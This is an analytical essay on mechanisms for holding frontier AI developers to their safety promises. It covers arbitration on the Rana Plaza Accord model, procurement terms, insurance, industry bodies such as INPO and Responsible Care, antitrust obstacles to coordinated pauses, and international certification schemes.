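On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Brands that bought clothes in Bangladesh generally had voluntary codes of conduct for their suppliers, and private auditors had visited two of the building's factories without examining its structure. Within weeks, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The Accord grew to include about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries, with over 1,600 suppliers, according to the law firm Covington (2018), which acted for the unions.

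The brands signed for five years and paid for the scheme in proportion to what they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Independent engineers inspected every factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The Accord published their findings for each factory by name, with a repair plan and deadlines. Each brand then had to require its suppliers to make the repairs, and had to negotiate prices or other terms that let the suppliers afford them. If a factory refused, all the signatories had to stop buying from it.

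A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization, ruled first on any complaint against a signatory. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose result the parties agree in advance to accept. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. The unions could therefore have collected an award against a Swedish brand through the Swedish courts, even though the factories were in Bangladesh. There is no comparable treaty for governments trying to collect fines abroad.

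The unions brought two cases in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* explains that the cases were about whether the brands had made suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines and made the repairs affordable. The tribunal let the claims proceed, and one brand settled in December 2017. The other settled a month later for $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund supporting the unions' work on pay and conditions, according to IndustriALL. The tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands met all the terms.

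The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) omits the company's name. Nobody outside the proceedings learned which brands were involved, so customers could not take their business elsewhere. Arbitration is usually confidential, which is partly why companies like it. A contract for AI companies could require publication of the company's name and the result, without the technical details.

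### What the Accord achieved

The Accord's engineers found more than 100,000 hazards, including locked exits and overloaded floors. Factories had fixed about 85% of them by the time the first agreement ended in 2018, although most factories missed their original deadlines. The Accord also barred well over 100 suppliers from selling to its members because they would not make repairs.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to arbitration. Walmart, Gap and other mostly American companies refused to sign, partly because they feared lawsuits, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Unions could not take its members to arbitration, yet the Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both schemes threatened suppliers with the loss of their main customers, and that threat was probably the main reason factories made repairs.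 But the Alliance might have been less ambitious without a stricter rival that campaigners could compare it with.

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with other workers in national surveys, and estimated that garment workers' conditions improved by 0.8 standard deviations after the collapse. That is a large change, but it includes the effects of both schemes and of everything else that foreign attention brought. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 84 Alliance factories. Where the buyers enforced a legal requirement to have worker safety committees, factories complied more often and did slightly better on measures of safety.

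The Accord was also vulnerable to opposition in the country where it operated. Factory owners objected to foreign inspectors who could ruin a business. After a long court battle, a new Bangladeshi body that gave the owners seats took over the inspections in 2020.

### Who could hold such a contract against an AI company?

The Accord put pressure on factories through their customers, and it gave the unions a claim against those customers. A frontier developer does not depend as heavily on any single group of buyers, but several parties could demand enforceable promises from it.

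A government that buys AI can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks its contract. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to include terms in their contracts for language models that require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and that charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract over a breach. Agencies could use similar terms to require a supplier to follow its own safety framework, give an outside evaluator access and report incidents.

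Federal contracts also give staff an unusually strong incentive to speak up. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who discovers the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers, and the former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. An AI engineer who knew that a promised safety test had never happened might have a similar case if the government had paid for the model relying on that promise.

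Procurement is limited as an enforcement tool because the buyer chooses what to enforce. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, the developer, not the customer, was insisting on restrictions. A ministry that has built its services around a model will also hesitate to cancel the contract. Small countries have little bargaining power on their own, but they could buy jointly.

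Cloud companies can act faster, because they can cut off the computers a model runs on. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts, and Parler went offline. A cloud contract could let the host suspend a model released in breach of its developer's safety promise. But Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, so they would lose money by enforcing such a term. They also develop competing models, so a developer might suspect their motives.

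Ordinary business customers have a real interest in safety, but most accept the developer's standard terms. A bank or hospital chain could negotiate for the right to see audit results and to end the contract without penalty. An arbitration clause would help the Nairobi hospital, which the Federal Trade Commission need not assist, because Kenya and the United States are both parties to the New York Convention, under which courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. The hospital could still probably recover only its own losses, and only for promises written into the contract.

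Unions and charities could protect the interests of people who are not customers of AI companies. Few AI developers have a workforce organised like the garment unions, but a charity could sign a safety contract with several developers at once. State officials have already obtained something similar from OpenAI. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it write its charitable mission into its new company's certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. On safety and security, the directors must consider only that mission. The group, which had campaigned against the restructuring, argues in its *Sept 2026 update* that these commitments cover exactly the kind of decisions OpenAI made before the Hugging Face attack.

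### Designing the penalty

A charity that sued over a broken safety promise would struggle to show what it had lost. Contract law mainly compensates the party that signed, and a charity loses no money when a developer skips a test. The contract could set a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm. In the earlier example, a penalty of $83 million would deter the early release if the chance of exposure were 60%. Lawyers might find it hard to justify even that amount, and the larger Accord settlement was less than 3% of it.

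A better approach would let an arbitrator order the company to keep its promise, for instance by withholding a model until an outside team has tested it. The process would need to be faster than the Accord cases, which took about two years. The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs one of the main arbitration services, already has emergency arbitrators who normally decide on temporary orders within 15 days. A developer could defy the order, but it would then have to explain to a court why it had ignored a procedure it had agreed to.

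The Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for AI companies, avoids some of these difficulties because it is a promise to pay money. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The donation would depend on the company's yearly profit as a share of the world's economic output. One illustrative schedule works like income tax bands:

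| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earns $100 billion a year owes nothing. One that earns $2.4 trillion owes about $251 billion, which is 1% of the $1.08 trillion in the second band plus 20% of the $1.2 trillion in the third.

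O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a binding contract and examined whether directors could lawfully sign one. They thought directors probably could, because American law gives them wide discretion over corporate donations and the expected cost is low, since the company will probably never have to pay. A judge could also easily work out what the company owed, because accountants already measure profit and the contract's schedule fixes the amount. The company's lawyers would look for other ways to avoid paying, such as moving profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, so the contract would have to cover the whole corporate group.

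The clause does nothing to prevent accidents, and no leading developer signed it in the years after its publication. It is still a useful model for safety promises because it specifies an amount, a trigger that outsiders can verify and who is entitled to the money. A developer could similarly promise to pay a fixed sum into a research fund for each week it sells a model without its safety report.

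### Responsible Care and its missing penalty

Companies can also hold one another to their promises through a trade association. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observes that associations have imposed environmental codes on members in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves. The American chemical industry had that reputation after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. In 1989 its main association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents, transport and relations with local communities. During the 1990s they assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

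King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a federal register of toxic emissions to follow thousands of American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same industry. This let them examine which companies had joined and whether members then improved faster than non-members.

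Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the underlying problems as adverse selection (bad performers join for the good reputation), moral hazard (members do less once they have it) and free riding (companies outside the programme benefit when the whole industry's reputation recovers).

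Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Members might have made the easy reductions before 1989, for example. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more years of data and a method designed to deal with this problem, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16%.

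The same two economists found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care made them about two-thirds less likely at members' plants. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, an industry code might work quite well against the theft of model weights, which would hurt the developer, but badly against risks that fall mostly on people outside the company.

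By 2002 the chemical association had changed the programme, introducing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have impartial checks and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

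### The nuclear operators and the UN Global Compact

American nuclear companies had both. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with all the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting.

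Besides the embarrassment, a poorly run plant faces higher insurance premiums, because the operators own a mutual insurer that uses INPO's ratings to set them. Federal law also makes all operators contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor, if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors behave. INPO is also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor.

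*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years while its managers resisted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure had achieved little before the regulator acted, but INPO's detailed record gave the directors reasons to replace the management rather than wait for the criticism to pass.

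Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. Over the same period, the regulator was tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience, so the decline can't all be attributed to INPO.

Expulsion alone has much less effect. The United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that began in 2000, asks companies to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They must publish a progress report each year, and the Compact has delisted thousands of companies that failed to do so. But it doesn't verify the reports, so a company can stay in by describing bad conduct in favourable terms. Berliner and Prakash (2015) found in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* that American members did worse than comparable non-members on costly improvements and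 better only on superficial ones. The threat of delisting therefore gets companies to file reports but gives them little reason to do anything else.

### AI's industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum admits companies that build frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to its work. It publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its public terms do not provide for inspections of members or set out a procedure for expelling them.

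China's AI Industry Alliance organised the safety commitments of December 2024, in which companies promised to set up safety teams, test models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier risks. A research institute under the industry ministry runs the alliance's secretariat. The commitments include no penalty, but Chinese companies must register public generative AI services with the internet regulator, which can refuse registration. The alliance's position is therefore closer to INPO's than the Frontier Model Forum's is, provided that the regulator considers whether a company has kept its promises, which the commitments do not require it to do.

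| Body | Entry | Monitoring | Penalty | Force behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Membership of the trade association | Self-assessment | None in practice | Public opinion |
| INPO | Running a US nuclear plant | Inspection about every two years | Bad ratings, dearer insurance | A regulator that can close plants |
| UN Global Compact | A letter from the chief executive | Unverified annual report | Delisting | Little |
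| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier models and a commitment to safety | None published | None published | None of its own |
| China's AI Industry Alliance commitments | Signing | None binding | None stated | A separate regulator that can refuse registration |

The Frontier Model Forum could quite easily give itself the power to expel members, but a company expelled for carelessness would become more dangerous because it would stop receiving warnings about weaknesses in its models. The forum could instead keep sending the company these warnings and take away its vote, its committee seats and its right to advertise its membership.

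Insurance looks more promising. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster, and nuclear companies set up mutual insurers partly because ordinary insurers would not offer all the cover they needed. AI developers could do the same and base each company's premium on ratings from outside inspectors. A careful company would then pay less every year, without anyone having to prove a breach. However, nuclear operators need insurance to keep their licences, and no such rule applies to frontier AI, so developers would have to want the insurance.

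### When safety cooperation looks like collusion

Antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to compete less, also limits how an industry body can penalise companies. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, which had told its members to cut off a dealer without giving him a hearing. An AI body that expelled a competitor would need fair procedures and good evidence, or it might have to pay damages to that company.

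An agreement to slow down is riskier still. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, without listening to excuses, and these include agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in releasing models might well count as one, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

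Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition was good for customers. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would have to expect years of litigation, with damages of three times the loss.

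The features that make a pause credible also make it easier to challenge under competition law. If each developer stops on its own initiative, there is no agreement to prosecute, but the developers also cannot hold one another to the pause. If they commit to one another, with verification and a penalty, they create written evidence of an agreement to restrict supply. Felstead also considers an intermediate arrangement, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pause. This is easier to defend, but if one company's failed test forces the others to stop work, a court may still treat the contracts as an agreement among competitors.

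The companies faced this problem in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and warned that some of this would need government support. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed his proposals the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September.

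The subscribers want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for these services. They claim that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which gives customers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything. If the court finds that they did agree, companies will have a good reason to stop discussing joint limits in public, where outsiders can at least see what they are proposing.

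Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, but Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Law360 reported that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

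For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether cooperation on AI safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. The panel's resistance to an exemption for large companies is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby.

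The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, and could add examples about AI safety. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it would sue over a specific plan. Such a letter would probably be enough for joint testing or warnings about security flaws. It would be less reassuring for a pause, because it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and it has no force abroad. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that European officials may also need persuading.

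### The proposals for shared capability limits

Two developers are now discussing the kind of agreement that raises all these problems. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed that companies adopt common limits. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a stated level. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

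They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a value that a company promised not to go below until its safeguards were ready.

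This limit is precise, but Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* why it may still be a bad one. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stop just short of the limit and then make its model far more capable by other means. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may prefer a measure that suits its own models, but it published its figures and offered to work on shared ones.

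The companies would also have to use the same test text, one that none of them had trained on. An evaluator could keep the text secret and run the test at each company. This would also help with antitrust law, since the evaluator could announce whether a model was within the limit without revealing its score to competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures tells competitors where it stands.

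The proposals so far contain a possible duty and some voluntary disclosure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify any such promise, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that bank supervisors are backed by government penalties.

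Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as something each company could adopt individually. This keeps the legal risk low, but it also lets a company drop the limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Customers could make the limit harder to drop, and the developers would not have to agree on anything among themselves. If a large government bought models only from companies that accepted an evaluator's limit, each developer would make its promise to that government, which could cancel the contract after a breach. The government would be setting its own purchasing terms, so the arrangement would look much less like a conspiracy among competitors.

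Felstead prefers a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying the law isn't collusion, but he doesn't expect one soon. A contract could start earlier and include a developer in Beijing or Paris, but only if that developer wanted the buyer's business enough to sign. Chinese companies sell little to the American government, so even a strict American purchasing rule would leave them free to pass the thresholds first.

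## International bodies that could review companies across borders

A purchasing rule affects only companies that want the buyer's business. An international body could in principle cover the other companies, since a frontier developer has its headquarters in one country but users in nearly every country. But most international bodies can deal only with states. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and a treaty normally binds the governments that ratify it, not the companies in their territory. If a developer in San Francisco breaks its safety framework, Kenya can complain to the US government, but that government never promised Kenya that the developer would follow the framework.

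### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The United Nations created two bodies for AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research in one report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report that a certain kind of safeguard usually fails, but it has no right to demand a company's documents, test its models or give it orders.

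The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together for up to two days a year. Accountability is one of its subjects, but it can't make rules or hear complaints, and its two co-chairs just write a summary of each meeting. After the second Dialogue, the General Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. Governments could ask for a stronger mandate then.

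The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel's first report warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. In a submission in May, CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, had asked for mechanisms to hold states and companies to their commitments (CCG and GNI, 2026).

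*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), lists four areas of agreement: AI's promise and risks, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these places a duty on companies. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, criticize the discussions for seldom making clear who was responsible for the harms they covered. They want the UN to set out mandatory disclosures and enforceable "red lines", and to give regulators and civil society practical tools such as procurement standards and incident-reporting systems.

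The tools are the more realistic request, because the UN needs no power over companies to publish a model contract clause that any health ministry could use. The panel could also help by describing which tests give reliable evidence of a dangerous capability, which would make it harder for a company to defend a weak test.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a system designed for a world in which international bodies deal with states. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, and the countries would regulate the companies. It would work in five steps:

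1. Governments and experts agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into law and sets up a regulator. In one version, the regulator licenses frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres.
3. The organisation checks the state's laws and whether the regulator can enforce them, and then certifies the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those states.
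5. If the members choose the stricter version, a state has to adopt these trade limits to be certified itself.

The fifth step is meant to stop governments from leaving it to one another to punish violators, as rival companies might. Under the stricter version, a government that kept trading freely with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one major market left, others could follow.

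States without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but they would still have to impose any penalty themselves. Two of the co-authors worked for Microsoft, which would need a licence under this system.

The proposal is about regulation, but it could also cover voluntary pledges. One of the minimum standards could require every certified state to penalise large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which California can already do.

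Agreeing on details would be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Trager and colleagues' proposal gives an example threshold of 10²⁴ computing operations, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Korean one.

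### A developer in an uncertified state

Suppose a developer is based in a country with no AI licensing law. It earns $1 billion a year from its main model, with 60% of that revenue coming from customers in certified states. It has published a safety framework and kept every promise in it.

When the trade limits begin, certified states stop importing the model because of where it comes from, despite this good record, and the developer loses $600 million a year. An accounting firm in a certified state has to replace the model in its software. Chipmakers in certified states can no longer supply the developer, and data centres there can't rent it computing power.

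The developer now has a strong reason to ask its government for a regulator. Suppose the government passes a law, asks the international organisation to do the technical monitoring, and gets its certificate a year later. The developer then obtains a licence and wins back its customers.

The developer then considers releasing a new model without the outside tests it promised, which would bring in an extra $200 million. If the regulator found out, it could suspend the licence for six months, and the developer would lose about $500 million in revenue. Under the keep-or-break condition, the developer has reason to keep its promise if the chance of detection and proof is at least 40%, even if breaking it would lose the developer no trust. If the regulator ignored the breach, the organisation could threaten the country's certificate. Every other AI exporter in the country would then want the regulator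 to act.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses states against ICAO's standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, regardless of how well they maintained their planes. The restriction hurt well-run airlines, but it also gave them a reason to press for a better regulator.

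Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Aircraft, for example, are much easier to stop at a border, whereas customers could reach a banned model over the internet or download its weights. A customs officer also can't tell whether an engineer used the model to design an imported washing machine. A government would probably have more success with a narrower ban on direct sales to banks, hospitals and public bodies, which keep records of what they buy.

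A narrower ban would also be easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow limits on trade that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Judges would ask whether a milder measure could have achieved the same goal. Trager and colleagues think limits based on an agreed international standard would probably be allowed if they were effective. But I expect the careful developer in the example would have a reasonable complaint unless it could get an exemption by accepting inspection.

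### Reviews that rely on reputation

A milder approach is to review states publicly and rely on reputational pressure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation based in Beijing, proposes this as part of a system centred on the UN. Yi Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Zeng had called for interoperable thresholds at the time of the Seoul summit, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the certification proposal.

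The plan includes regular public reviews of whether countries and international organisations keep their commitments. A continuing assessment of each country's participation would affect its international reputation, which is meant to discourage governments from leaving agreements. Hearings would examine whether major decisions followed fair procedures. Companies would have to carry out standardised risk assessments, share the results and accept safety audits. A new arbitration procedure would settle disputes between companies, governments and the public.

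The reputation mechanism thus applies to countries, and the plan does not specify who would audit the companies. MiniMax, one of the contributors, has not published the safety framework it promised under the Seoul commitments. A review of China's own commitments would miss this because the company made the promise, not the government. Reviewers would have to ask each government what it had done about the pledges of companies based in its country.

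The World Internet Conference names the WTO's trade policy reviews and the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models, but the two have little in common.

The WTO reviews every member's trade policies, every three years for the four largest traders and less often for the others. WTO staff and the government under review each write a report, and other members ask questions. Under WTO rules, the reviews are not a basis for enforcing obligations. Their main attraction as a model for AI is that they include the United States and China. In an AI version, Brazil could publicly ask American officials what they had done about a developer that broke its own framework. However, three years may be too long between reviews, because a developer can release several generations of models in that time.

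IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material, take samples and install cameras. Their right to do so comes from agreements that states without nuclear weapons must sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The council then imposed sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could have vetoed them.

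The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency only voluntarily. This makes the agency a poor template for overseeing frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and similar rules would exempt them from mandatory inspection. AI models are also harder to track than uranium, because their weights can be copied in secret. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, and Trager and colleagues suggest an international register of them.

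| Body | What it inspects | By what right | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | A state's oversight of aviation | Membership and an agreement with the state | None of its own; other states can restrict the country's airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | A state's oversight of shipping | Treaties that the state has joined | None of its own; foreign ports can detain or delay ships |
| Financial Action Task Force | Laws against money laundering and how well they work | Political commitment, without a treaty | Public lists that make foreign banks more cautious |
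| WTO trade policy review | A government's trade policies | WTO membership | Embarrassment |
| IAEA | Nuclear material and sites | Safeguards agreements | Referral to the Security Council |

The Financial Action Task Force may be the most useful precedent, because it has no treaty and still persuades governments to change their laws. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. Listing countries that fall short on AI, as the task force does for money laundering, might produce many new laws and regulators without showing whether any developer had become more careful.

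### The draft treaty on transnational corporations

A treaty could also require governments to open their courts to people harmed by foreign companies. In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council approved a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa to negotiate a treaty on transnational corporations and human rights. Twenty members voted in favour, including China, India and Kenya. Fourteen voted against, including the United States, Japan and all the EU countries on the council. Negotiators had produced several drafts by July 2026, but states had not adopted the treaty.

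The 2023 draft puts duties on states rather than directly on companies. A state that joined would have to make companies look for human rights abuses in their business and supply chains and try to prevent them. It would also have to hold companies liable for abuses, let victims sue in the company's home country as well as where the harm happened, and help other states collect evidence and enforce judgments. A committee of experts would review each state's progress, but it couldn't fine anyone.

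These duties would help with some of the problems foreign victims face. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed former content moderators to sue Meta there, although the company argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. If the moderators win and Meta refuses to pay, they may need an American court to enforce the judgment. The treaty would require an American court to assist them only if the United States had joined.

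Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries called for the treaty's adoption "without delay" in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation. They argue that a few American and Chinese corporations control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in poorer countries supply minerals, energy and badly paid labour for training models. They want the treaty to cover abuses throughout the data and AI supply chains. They think earlier summits ignored these problems, and the pledges made there do contain very little about the people who label data.

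The treaty fits some safety promises better than others. If a developer skipped a promised test and someone then used its model to help poison a water supply, victims could cite the broken promise in a lawsuit, for example for negligence. If nobody was hurt, no victim could sue. A regulator might still penalise the developer for failing to look for risks, but only if national law treated the test as part of a duty to do so.

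### What happens if Washington or Beijing refuses?

Aneja and Gupta note that the United States stayed away from the Geneva Dialogue, or took part only at its edges. A certification system would be very hard to run against US wishes. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, cites a RAND analysis that found American services received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese services about 6%. If neither country had a certificate, other states would have to ban almost every chatbot their citizens used.

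Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states while still giving the others a say, or starting with a small club of countries that already trust one another. A club would be quicker to set up, but countries left out might not accept its standards. Some of them might prefer the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

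Importing states can set conditions for their own markets without the consent of a company's home government. This is probably the best reply to the objection that international law depends on consent. These states may still face retaliation, however. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Conditions on public purchases, or extra tests before a hospital may use a model from an uncertified state, would be less provocative than a ban. They would follow the practice of ports, which can inspect ships from badly rated countries more often without turning them all away.

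Secrecy is a more technical problem. Developers and their governments won't want foreign inspectors to learn how the best models work. Under the certification proposal, national regulators inspect the companies and pass on as little information as possible to the international organisation, which must trust a regulator that may want to protect its own country's industry. The organisation could check facts that reveal no technical secrets, such as how many inspectors the regulator employs, how often they visit and whether it has ever suspended a licence. A regulator that had licensed six frontier developers for five years and never found a fault would deserve closer scrutiny.

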